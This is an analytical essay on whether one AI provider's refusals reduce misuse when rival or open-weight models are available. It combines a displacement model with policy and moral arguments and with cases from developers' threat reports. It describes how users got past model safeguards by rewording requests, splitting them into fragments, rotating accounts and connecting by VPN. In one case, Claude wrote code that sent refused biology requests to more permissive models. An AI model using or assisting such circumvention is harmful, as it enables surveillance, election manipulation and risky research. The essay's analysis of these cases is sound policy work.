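# Whether one AI provider's refusals reduce misuse when other providers will serve

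## What a provider's refusal is, and where a refused user can go

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer the public access to general-purpose AI models. They also decline some requests, ban some accounts, block some countries and keep some models from general release. Each of these is a refusal when the company does it to keep its models from helping with fraud, hacking, covert propaganda or weapons.

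A refusal applies only to the company that makes it. The person it turns away may carry on by going to a competitor or downloading a model that no company supervises. Continuing a refused misuse by another route is called displacement, and whatever the person turns to is called a substitute. How much harm one refusal prevents depends on how often people find a substitute and how well it works for them.

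Refusing users is routine and happens on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, about 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The total doesn't show how many dangerous users were banned, because it counts accounts rather than people and includes bans for breaching the terms of service and for use from unsupported countries. It also doesn't show how many banned users then opened new accounts.

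### What each form of refusal requires the provider to know

Declining a request takes the least knowledge, because the provider can act on the text alone. In its help pages for cybersecurity customers, OpenAI distinguishes between the model declining to help in its response and a separate system blocking, slowing or rerouting the request before the model completes it. Anthropic built rerouting into Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. Classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse, pass flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. The user is refused the newer model's help but still gets an answer, though a worse one. Rerouting happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

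A refusal can also cover only part of what a customer is doing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that appeared to support the Chinese government's priorities. The group could not get ChatGPT to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, but did get it to edit images for posts about electricity prices and AI infrastructure.

Intent is hard to judge from text alone, because a question about a software flaw reads the same whether a defender or an attacker types it. A provider with no other information must either let some attackers through or turn away honest people. Anthropic openly chose the latter for Fable 5, sending most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model.

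To know which accounts to ban, a provider needs records of past requests. Some attacks show up only as a pattern across many requests that look harmless one by one, which is among the reasons Anthropic now keeps 30 days of traffic on its strongest models. But a ban applies to an account, and a person can have several. To ban the person, the provider has to know who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the requirements: a physical government document and perhaps a live selfie, and, for an organisation, its legal name, address and registration number as well. Anthropic asks for this only in certain cases.

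A regional block depends on a customer's location and, increasingly, on its ownership. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from barred countries, including China, kept reaching Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Anthropic therefore extended the block to any entity that companies in those regions own by more than 50%, directly or indirectly. A provider needs company records to enforce such a rule, because an internet address doesn't show who owns a company. Individuals can get around a block more easily. RTÉ noted that some people in China use ChatGPT and Claude through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country.

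With a restricted model tier, the provider refuses everyone until they show who they are and what they want the model for. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. OpenAI runs a comparable programme, Daybreak, which reduces refusals for approved security work. Individuals can apply for its lower tier if they have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. The higher tier is for approved businesses, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, refuses less only in that tier. OpenAI forbids members to resell or pass on their access. A restricted tier is probably the hardest form of refusal to get round alone,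 since a new email address doesn't help the applicant. It also makes an approved account worth stealing, which would explain why OpenAI requires the security key.

### The routes open to a refused user

The easiest option for a refused user is to try the same provider again. They can reword the request or try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the safeguards. They can open a new account or connect from another country. They can also buy resold access, which is use of the provider's model through stolen keys, shared accounts or unauthorised intermediaries. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a threat report (a developer's publication on misuse it found and stopped on its own service), describes accounts that sought information about US persons and federal buildings. The operators connected by VPN, probably from mainland China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT.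 A user who regains access this way may have the original model at full strength, but the traffic still passes through the provider's servers, and the provider may catch them again.

A refused user can also try another provider's closed model, meaning one that people can reach only through a service the provider controls. That service has its own safeguards, which may be stricter or looser on the matter in question. OpenAI observed that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. A user who does this loses only one of several tools when a provider refuses.

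The user can also run an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numerical parameters, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. If the developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced of these models only several months behind the best closed ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and to fine-tune (train further on new examples). They distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. More importantly, they point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards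 from a model once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without having the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

A refused user can also do without AI, which for some kinds of misuse is less of a hindrance than one might expect. OpenAI traced seven posts that a Russia-linked network generated with a single prompt, and found six of them on X. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The number of views seems to have depended much more on the account's audience than on the machine-written text, and a refusal by ChatGPT would not have taken that audience away.

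Finally, the user may give up. The provider hopes for this outcome, but it is the hardest to confirm, because the provider can't tell from its own service whether a user has abandoned the plan or switched to a downloaded model on a laptop.

### What a closed provider can do that nobody can do with downloaded weights

Every request to a closed model goes through its provider. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), this lets the provider check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, enforce a usage policy, and patch or withdraw a model that turns out to be hazardous.

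Anthropic did the last two within weeks of each other. In June 2026 the US government declared Anthropic's most advanced models a security risk and barred all non-US users, and the company suspended access (*Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model*, Good Morning America, 2026). By 1 July Fable 5 was back with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had prompted the government's move.

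A developer cannot enforce refusals once a model is running on someone else's computer. Users can easily switch off filters that ship with open weights, and further training can undo the refusals trained into the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have.

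Companies still have some control over access to open-weight models. A company can host one as a service and ban users from it, though a banned user can then download the same weights. Platforms that distribute models can delete harmful versions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier for casual users and a weak one for motivated ones. A developer can also choose who gets access before it releases the weights. The Chinese company Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3, then widened access through its own service, and finally published the weights, after which it could no longer refuse anyone.

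### Answers, harm and sight

People who argue about whether refusals work often conflate three questions: whether the user still gets an answer, whether the harm still happens, and whether anyone can still see it. One case in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how much the answers can differ.

In mid-October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. The plan had six elements, including fake complaints from supposed foreign residents and accusations of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was plainly the same campaign, now under way.

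So ChatGPT had given no plan, and it is unknown whether another model did. The wider programme ran DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, on its own machines, but the draft was already detailed and its writers could have finished it without help.

The campaign achieved very little. The videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had at most four views each, and its most popular meme on the art-sharing site Pixiv had 108. The refusal can't be credited with this, because social media platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, according to the user, and nobody knows how the campaign would have done with ChatGPT's help.

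OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back for copy-editing. If the user had also done the copy-editing on a local model, the October refusal would have looked like a success. Banning a user has a drawback that declining a request does not, because the provider can no longer observe someone who may well continue.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a given model improves a person's ability to do harm, compared with what they could manage without it, for instance with a search engine. If a novice can complete two of the ten steps in writing a piece of malware with web searches alone, and five with a model's help, the uplift is three steps. An expert who could already complete all ten gains no new ability, though the model might still save them a month.

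Marginal risk is the risk that a decision, such as a release or an access rule, adds to what existing alternatives already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) framed the debate over open models in these terms, with closed models and web search as the baseline. Suppose ten downloadable models already write convincing phishing emails. An eleventh that writes them equally well adds almost no marginal risk, even though any of the eleven gives an unskilled scammer real uplift. OpenAI reasoned this way before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared the model's biological and cyber capabilities with those of three open-weight models that were already available (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse.

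With this method, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could pass every test while the total risk climbs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this. Tse and colleagues note that, in practice, most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with a baseline.

### Two policy claims

Some people in the policy debate claim that a single provider's refusal only moves misuse to its competitors. They think only a sector-wide obligation, a legal duty that binds every provider in a jurisdiction to the same safeguards, can stop it. Their opponents defend a duty to serve, a legal or contractual rule that limits a provider's freedom to refuse lawful customers or lawful uses. They argue that this rule would add little danger because anyone can already download a capable open-weight model.

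Disputes over nondiscrimination duties depend on these claims. Such a duty would oblige an AI company to serve lawful customers on equal terms, roughly as a telephone company must. Depending on its wording, it could forbid bans on mere suspicion, regional blocks that no law requires, and model tiers reserved for vetted customers, because all of these turn away people who have broken no law. The duty would allow whatever harm those refusals now prevent. That is close to none if nearly every refused user carries on as before, but the duty would remove an effective safeguard if many give up or do noticeably worse with a substitute.

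The arguments for a sector-wide obligation and for a duty to serve both assume that substitutes are easy to find. The first assumes that rival providers will serve a refused user, while the second assumes that open-weight models are good enough for the misuse in question. Strong open-weight models would support a duty to serve and weaken the case for a sector-wide obligation, because a rule that binds only companies running a service doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded. If open-weight models fall well short, a sector-wide obligation could work and a duty to serve could do real harm.

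## A model of displacement: when one refusal prevents harm

Even if most refused users carry on, a refusal can prevent much of the harm they would have done. In a simple model, 100% is the harm expected if a provider served all harmful users. The provider refuses a share d of this harmful use. If everyone it refused gave up, harm would fall by d.

Some won't give up, so the saving shrinks by whatever harm they go on to do. Let sᵢ be the share of refused users who take route i, with giving up counted as a route so that the shares add up to one. Let rᵢ be the relative harm of that route: the harm to expect from it, as a fraction of the harm to expect had the first provider served. Multiplying s by r for each route and adding up the results gives the fraction of the refused harm that happens anyway. Hence:

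share of expected harm prevented = d × (1 − Σ sᵢrᵢ)

This is bookkeeping, and hard to dispute. People who disagree about whether refusals work are mostly disagreeing about the numbers that go into it.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A provider refuses 80% of harmful use (d = 0.8), and the users it refuses split as follows.

| Route after refusal | Share of refused users (s) | Relative harm (r) | s × r |
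|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Goes on without AI | 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Uses another closed provider | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Uses an open-weight model | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.48 |

So 48% of the refused harm still happens, and the refusals prevent the other 52% even though four in five refused users carry on in this example. Since the provider refuses only 80% of harmful use, the overall reduction is 0.8 × 0.52, or about 42%.

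The result is fairly sensitive to guesses that are hard to check. If the 20% who seemed to give up had switched to an open-weight model, the reduction would be 32%. If open-weight models were nearly as good as the refused one, with a relative harm of 0.9, it would be 34%.

The table's shares of users can also mislead unless the users on each route would have done about the same amount of harm. In practice, the most dangerous users are probably also the best at finding substitutes. For example, a provider might refuse 90 amateurs, who would each have done one unit of harm, and ten professionals, who would each have done 20. The relative harm of the next-best route is 0.2 for the amateurs and 0.9 for the professionals. The average relative harm per person is 0.27, which suggests that the refusals prevent 73% of the harm. Weighting each person by the harm they would have done raises the average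 to 0.68, so the refusals prevent only about 32% of the harm.

### When the result is zero or negative

A refusal prevents no harm if the weighted relative harm equals one. That happens only if practically every refused user switches to a substitute that serves them as well as the original would have.

Relative harm can also exceed one, because the expected harm from a served user is already reduced by the chance that the provider catches them partway. If the provider would have stopped 40% of the harmful users it served before they did any damage, the same people using an equally good but unmonitored model would have a relative harm of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Even an unmonitored model only 70% as useful gives 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. If all refused users moved to that weaker model, refusing 80% of harmful use would raise total harm by about 13%.

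The negative case requires a provider to serve people it could have refused and then stop a large share of them in time, which seems a demanding condition. Watching users is not enough, since in the Takaichi case the returning user showed OpenAI a campaign that was already running.

### Refusal as delay

The formula describes a single moment, but substitutes improve over time. When a provider withholds a model altogether, the effect is often better described as a delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats it this way, assuming that each kind of user finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that a user still has none after t years is e^(−λt). The illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95, which gives an average wait of a little over a year. At that rate, 39% would still lack a substitute after one year and 6%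 after three.

A sophisticated adversary can pursue several routes at once, including theft, access through intermediaries, a rival's release and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The rates of these routes add up, so someone with three routes that would each take three years on average waits an average of one year for whichever comes first. Closing one route lengthens the average wait to a year and a half.

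Commey puts opportunistic users' rate of finding substitutes near zero, so withholding a model keeps almost its full effect on them. The paper's main warning is that defenders who lack the adversaries' resources may also be slow to find substitutes. If they are slower than the adversaries, withholding gives the adversaries an advantage. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since release also gives opportunists access and nobody can recall the weights. Which policy is best depends strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

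The model assumes that users find substitutes independently, but a single strong open-weight release gives everyone a substitute on the same day. It also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless. But Commey notes that an AI model may be good enough for finding software flaws and not for carrying out an intrusion by itself, so relative harm has to be estimated task by task.

### The user who tries every provider

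Some users try more than one substitute, taking the same request to one provider after another until one answers. If each of N providers serves the request with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one serves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten providers that each refuse 90% of the time, a user who is willing to try them all has about a 65% chance of getting an answer.

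If one of the ten providers becomes stricter, the user's chance of being served falls by the increase in that provider's refusal rate times the probability that all the others refuse, so the reduction is largest when the others are strict too. Raising its refusal rate from 90% to 100% lowers the chance by 3.9 percentage points when the other nine each refuse 90% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁹), and by 9.1 points when they each refuse 99% of the time (0.1 × 0.99⁹). If even one of the others always serves, the stricter policy doesn't change the user's chance.

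Rewording a request raises the user's chance of getting an answer. If each provider's responses to three versions of the request were independent, the user would succeed 96% of the time. But a project may need many answers. If it needs five, and each request has an independent 65% chance of finding a willing provider, the user gets all five only about 12% of the time and otherwise has to do the missing steps some other way.

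*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of conversational AI and domestic violence, argues that one provider's refusal does not prevent generation across the ecosystem, because people can switch easily between models and safety thresholds differ. This is right about whether an answer is available somewhere, which is all the search calculation measures. The displacement formula measures harm, which a refusal can reduce even when another provider would answer. A user may give up after the fourth provider, or may get help only from the tenth, whose model may be the weakest of the ten.

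### Why refusals are correlated

The 65% figure assumes that providers refuse independently, which is unrealistic. A blatantly harmful request looks blatant to all of them. They also train on similar data, and many answer to the same laws. *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset built to study excessive refusals, offers some evidence of overlap. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. For Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, the overlap with other models was above 80%, which suggests that they mostly refused prompts that other models also refused.

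These figures are only a rough guide. An overlap of 67% shows correlation only if Claude refused well under 67% of all the prompts, and a dataset about excessive refusals doesn't measure how models treat plainly harmful requests. The models also disagree on many prompts, which a persistent user can exploit.

Correlation between providers' refusals changes the result a lot. Suppose the average refusal rate is still 90%, but 80% of harmful requests are blatant and 20% are ambiguous. Each provider refuses blatant requests 99% of the time and ambiguous ones 54% of the time. The user's overall chance of finding a willing provider then drops from 65% to 28%. Nearly all ambiguous requests succeed somewhere, but fewer than one in ten blatant ones do. If only one provider raises its refusal rate on ambiguous requests by ten percentage points, a persistent user's chance of success on them falls by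 about 0.04 points. If that provider instead lowers its refusal rate on blatant requests by ten points, the user's chance of success on those rises by about nine points.

So one provider's refusal seems to do the most good when the other providers would also refuse, and very little when the request is hard to judge. Displacement also makes mistaken refusals less harmful, because an honest researcher who asks an ambiguous question and is refused by one company will probably get an answer from another.

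Different providers' safeguards can also fail on the same prompt. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* cites evidence that some jailbreaks carry over from one system to another, although unevenly. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards is then more likely to defeat the next company's than it would be if their failures were independent.

### Weakest links

Economists call this structure a weakest-link public good. A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it, and economists usually assume that the amount available is the sum of the members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible. The group gets the largest contribution under the best-shot rule and the smallest under the weakest-link rule, which Hirshleifer (1985) wrote as X = min xᵢ in a correction to the paper. For example, if different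 landowners each build a stretch of a sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch.

Protection against a persistent user is close to a weakest-link good. If one provider always serves, and serves equally well, the strictness of the others adds nothing. In theory, this discourages free riding, because under a weakest-link rule nobody can leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. AI companies differ from the players in those experiments in at least one way, because a company that relaxes its rules may win paying customers from the others.

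An open-weight model without safeguards is in effect a provider that never refuses. If it were as good as the best closed models, other providers' refusals would make no difference to anyone able to run it. If it is worse, refusals by the better providers still deny users the extra capability. Cornes and Hartley (2007) study "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contributions matter most but larger ones still count. Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest contribution counts, is the extreme case. AI refusals fit the weaker-link description better than the pure weakest-link one, and how much better depends on the capability lag, the number of months by which open-weight models trail closed ones.

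### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful, public-spirited providers would serve too many harmful requests. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers N agents who can each take some action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if the action is good on balance, but judges its value with some random error. If the action is in fact bad and each agent has probability p of thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same expression as for the persistent user. In the paper's example, each agent errs about 16% of the time, so with four agents the chance that at least one errs is about 50%.

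The unilateralist's curse applies most directly to publishing weights, because one company's decision to publish determines the outcome for all the others. Disagreement alone can cause it, without greed or carelessness, so urging companies to be more conscientious won't remove it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their reasoning, or that each asks what it should believe given that everyone else decided against acting. In their example, a sole agent should go ahead if the value looks positive at all, while each of four agents should wait until it looks one standard deviation above zero. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also recommends deferring to existing laws and customs where the curse would disappear if everyone did so.

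Conformity has its own risks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply to Bostrom and colleagues, stresses their concession that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. People who acted against the consensus have sometimes been right. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a good project needs everyone's participation and one overcautious agent can block it. A single AI provider can rarely block an honest customer or a determined criminal, because either can usually go to another provider.

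### "If I don't, someone else will"

A provider discouraged by this may conclude that it might as well serve. The philosopher Jonathan Glover analysed this old excuse in a 1975 essay whose Polish translation is *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons, admits that it would be better if nobody did the work, and adds, correctly, that another scientist would take the job. Some people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way.

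The excuse that another provider would serve the request anyway combines a causal claim, that serving it makes no difference, with a moral claim, that serving it is therefore acceptable. The displacement formula is relevant only to the causal claim.

Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, observes that the existence of other willing sellers isn't enough to show whether a refusal makes a difference. One also has to know how much they can supply, when, and at what price, and whether they might refuse later. An extra seller may push prices down, so that the buyer gets more weapons. Christensen adds that buyers usually have a reason for choosing a particular supplier, such as quality or price, so sellers should presume that a sale makes a difference until the evidence shows otherwise. The same presumption seems sensible for AI, because someone who tried a particular model first probably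 expected it to be better, cheaper or easier to use than the alternatives.

Glover also considers side effects. The scientist who declines could do useful research instead, and declining on principle may influence colleagues. It can also start what Glover calls a spiral, in which each person's choice changes how many others later make the same choice. A company's refusal might make a practice disreputable or give a regulator a working example to copy. It might also just send a customer to a competitor, and one can't tell in advance which effect will be larger.

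The reasoning for serving is also circular in the weakest-link case. If ten providers each serve because the other nine would, each is right about the others, but the harm happens only because all ten reason this way. No single provider can prevent the harm by refusing, but a common rule could change all ten decisions at once.

Glover separates these cases from ones in which each contribution is tiny. A hundred armed bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates, and each pleads that no villager could notice losing one bean. The villagers still lose their lunch, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. *Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) also rejects the excuse for tiny contributions. By this reasoning, the harm counts if a provider's service adds 1% to the volume of scam messages, but the reasoning doesn't apply if another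 provider would have sent exactly the same messages.

Suppose the causal claim is true. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why this troubles consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. If an act changes nothing, they have no result to condemn. Glover argues that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help, because a full description of the act includes the fact that somebody else would otherwise do it. He also rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that evil may come into the world but not through me, as showing too much concern with keeping one's own hands clean. He would accept the no-difference argument where side effects don't change the verdict, but adds that it may sometimes be better not to publicise this.

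Many philosophers disagree. Christensen discusses a case from Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers Jim, a traveller, some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager is no worse off if Jim accepts, but accepting is surely wrong. One explanation is that Jim would be exploiting the villager's plight for gain, and a company paid to assist a fraud that would happen anyway could be accused of the same thing. Christensen also replies to consequentialists that people targeted with a weapon may reasonably see each supplier's willingness to sell as a further insult, and that this harm adds up even when the weapons are interchangeable.

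A company may have reason to refuse even if refusing prevents nothing, and a refusal that prevents some harm may still be unjustified if it turns away too many honest users. For a law on access, whether refusing prevents harm matters most, since the law has to protect third parties whatever a company's conscience permits. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, argues that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference.

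### What the evidence has to supply

The evidence has to show which refused users switch to another provider. The useful figure is the share of the harm refused users could do that comes from those who switch, rather than the share of refused accounts that switch. This figure probably differs a great deal between bored teenagers and state hacking units.

The evidence also has to show what people switch to after a refusal, and how much providers' refusals overlap. The first matters because a common rule can cover another closed provider but not a downloaded model. The overlap should be measured on plainly harmful requests, with several attempts at each.

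Capability lags and uplift trials can help to estimate the loss from switching, but a lag in months still has to be converted into a value for r. A six-month lag might not hinder a fraudster at all, if last year's model already writes convincing messages, but it might prevent someone attempting a harder task from finishing it. The estimate also has to reflect who does the harm. How much novices lose without the best model is weak evidence of how much a professional team would lose, and if professionals do most of the harm, their loss largely determines the result.

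## Developers' threat reports: what banned users did next

Most of the public evidence about what refused users do next comes from the companies that refused them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish threat reports, and some of their cases describe whether a user opened a new account, switched to a rival's model or went back to working without AI. These cases show fairly well how displacement happens, but they are a poor guide to how common it is because a company usually can't see what users do after it bans them.

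### How a threat report is made

An investigation can start with an automated alert or a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one that began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. In another case, Meta gave OpenAI a lead on a Russian operation aimed at Africa. Investigators read the account's requests, look for other accounts with the same infrastructure or habits, and search the internet for text the model wrote. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators looking into AI-generated social media posts found a much broader operation, built around a supposed expert community in Israel whose website carried copied and misattributed academic work.

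Identifying who is behind an account is harder, and the clues are often small. One group claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy, but OpenAI placed it in mainland China, partly because its members typed in simplified rather than traditional characters. Anthropic's attributions are often tentative too. It has only low confidence that a user who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of it.

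The company then bans every account it can link to the operation and passes indicators, such as web domains, network addresses and account names, to other companies and sometimes to governments. It also estimates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6. Category 4 means mainstream media carried the material.

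Anthropic notes that it cannot directly observe an influence operation once the operation goes live. A threat report can therefore cover what a user did after a ban only if the user comes back, another company finds them, or the campaign leaves public traces.

### A campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

The best-documented case is the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which ChatGPT refused to help plan in mid-October 2025. The user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, wanted to discredit Takaichi for criticising the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report that covered five of the six elements in the original plan, leaving out only the positive comments about Inner Mongolia. The report also claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags.

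Investigators could search for the campaign's hashtags. One of them, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", appeared in small quantities on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October. A YouTube channel that used it dated from 27 October. In November the same memes appeared under a more idiomatic Japanese version of the phrase, which suggests that someone was still correcting the campaign's Japanese.

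The refusal may have delayed the campaign, but by no more than about two weeks, and possibly not at all.

It is less clear which substitute the user found, if any. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they do not appear to come from OpenAI's models. But the cartoons don't show that another model planned the campaign, which is what ChatGPT had refused to do. The user wrote in one monthly update that local teams had tried DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, an image-recognition model. OpenAI could not confirm this, and no evidence links those models to the Takaichi plan. The user also put the province's influence staff at 300, so people could have done the planning by hand.

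The harm is also hard to judge. Hardly anyone saw the posts that OpenAI found, and the user's other reports suggest that this was normal. In one of them, the user's unit counted over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 drew more than 300 shares or comments. A campaign planned by ChatGPT would probably have failed too. If so, the relative harm was close to one, but there was almost no harm either way.

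View counts are a bad measure of harassment, though, because the intended audience may be one person. The same user described dissidents who posted less or gave up under pressure from the wider programme, which included a fake obituary for one of them. OpenAI found public traces of the obituary campaign but could not verify everything the user claimed. Refusing to help with such harassment could matter a great deal to the target even if view counts stayed the same.

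### Trying the same provider again

In the threat reports, users who are refused most often return to the same provider, though this is partly because providers look for misuse on their own services.

Users sometimes got past a refusal by asking again. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. The refusal did not prevent the misuse, because the user, who had links to China's police, prompted Claude again and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target for control. Anthropic concedes that Claude was right to refuse at first and that further prompting overcame the refusal.

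Other users reworded requests that had been refused. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, with about a thousand fake X accounts and voter profiles for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Claude refused at several points, once after identifying a document as material for political defamation. The operator negotiated blander language and kept building towards the same capability.

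A refusal can still change the content a user produces. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator who produced content for a radio station asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. A story without names is less dangerous to the people it would have named. But someone could have added names to the finished script without AI, and Anthropic does not say whether anyone did.

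Splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces is a more technical version of the same tactic. Claude accepted about one in ten of the openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying tools. The user had more success with fragments spread over smaller sessions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who did much the same. ChatGPT refused direct requests for exploits and keyloggers, so the developer asked for building blocks and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that the developer gained anything unavailable from public sources. The refusals may still have slowed the developer down and required the skill to put the pieces together.

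A banned user can open another account. One person in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news for supporters of the Awami League, which had lost power. A program called "fake_news_3.py" requested batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The operator was also avoiding usage limits, so 29 accounts does not mean 29 bans. Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built detection based on the program's behaviour. OpenAI has seen scam centres restart after bans too, with a few details changed.

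### Moving to another model

Many operations in these reports involve more than one company's models, often because the user had different tools for different jobs. Using a second model counts as displacement only if it took over work that the first had refused, so counting all of these operations would overstate how common displacement is.

| Case | Other model or tool | Did a refusal come first? |
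|---|---|---|
| Platform for virologists (Anthropic) | A competitor's model | Yes |
| Z.AI's copying of US models (Anthropic) | An older Claude model and another US company's best model | Yes, in effect: safeguards spoiled the results |
| "A2Z" influence operation (OpenAI) | Claude | OpenAI acted first, but the actor may already have used both |
| Kenyan political tweets (Anthropic) | ChatGPT | Unclear |
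| "Stop News" influence operation (OpenAI) | Other companies' video tools | A ban came first, but the group also returned to ChatGPT |
| Chinese-language phishing group (OpenAI) | DeepSeek, at least as a plan | None reported |
| Russian articles for African websites (OpenAI) | Google's Gemini, for images | None reported |
| Network of fake dating apps (Anthropic) | A small text model and an image editor | None reported |
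| Chinese software for jamming radar (Anthropic) | A model on the user's own network | None reported |

The platform for virologists is the clearest case of displacement. It served dozens of researchers, some with military links, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The grant application that triggered the alert was for experiments to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, since the same work can be useful for vaccine research.

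The platform's developers knew Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, so they built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days. The developers then changed the service to send biology requests straight to more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if Claude received a prompt it would normally refuse. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

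In the model of a user who tries one provider after another, persistence is a trait of the user, and most people's persistence is limited. In this case, software did the searching, and a customer might never have known that Claude refused. If such services spread, even impatient users will behave like persistent ones. It is unclear how much worse the permissive models were, but the researchers kept using Claude to edit their papers, so they evidently still saw some value in it.

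Z.AI was collecting Claude's answers to train its own models, and in particular wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of leading US models. It first tried Claude Fable but gave up when the safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then moved to another Claude model, Opus 4.6, and to a competing US company's leading model, expressly because they judged these models' safeguards to be weaker. Threat reports rarely establish why a user switched models.

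The cases involving two companies are harder to interpret. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z", and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to the same actor. The actor may have moved to Claude after OpenAI's ban, or may have had accounts with both companies all along.

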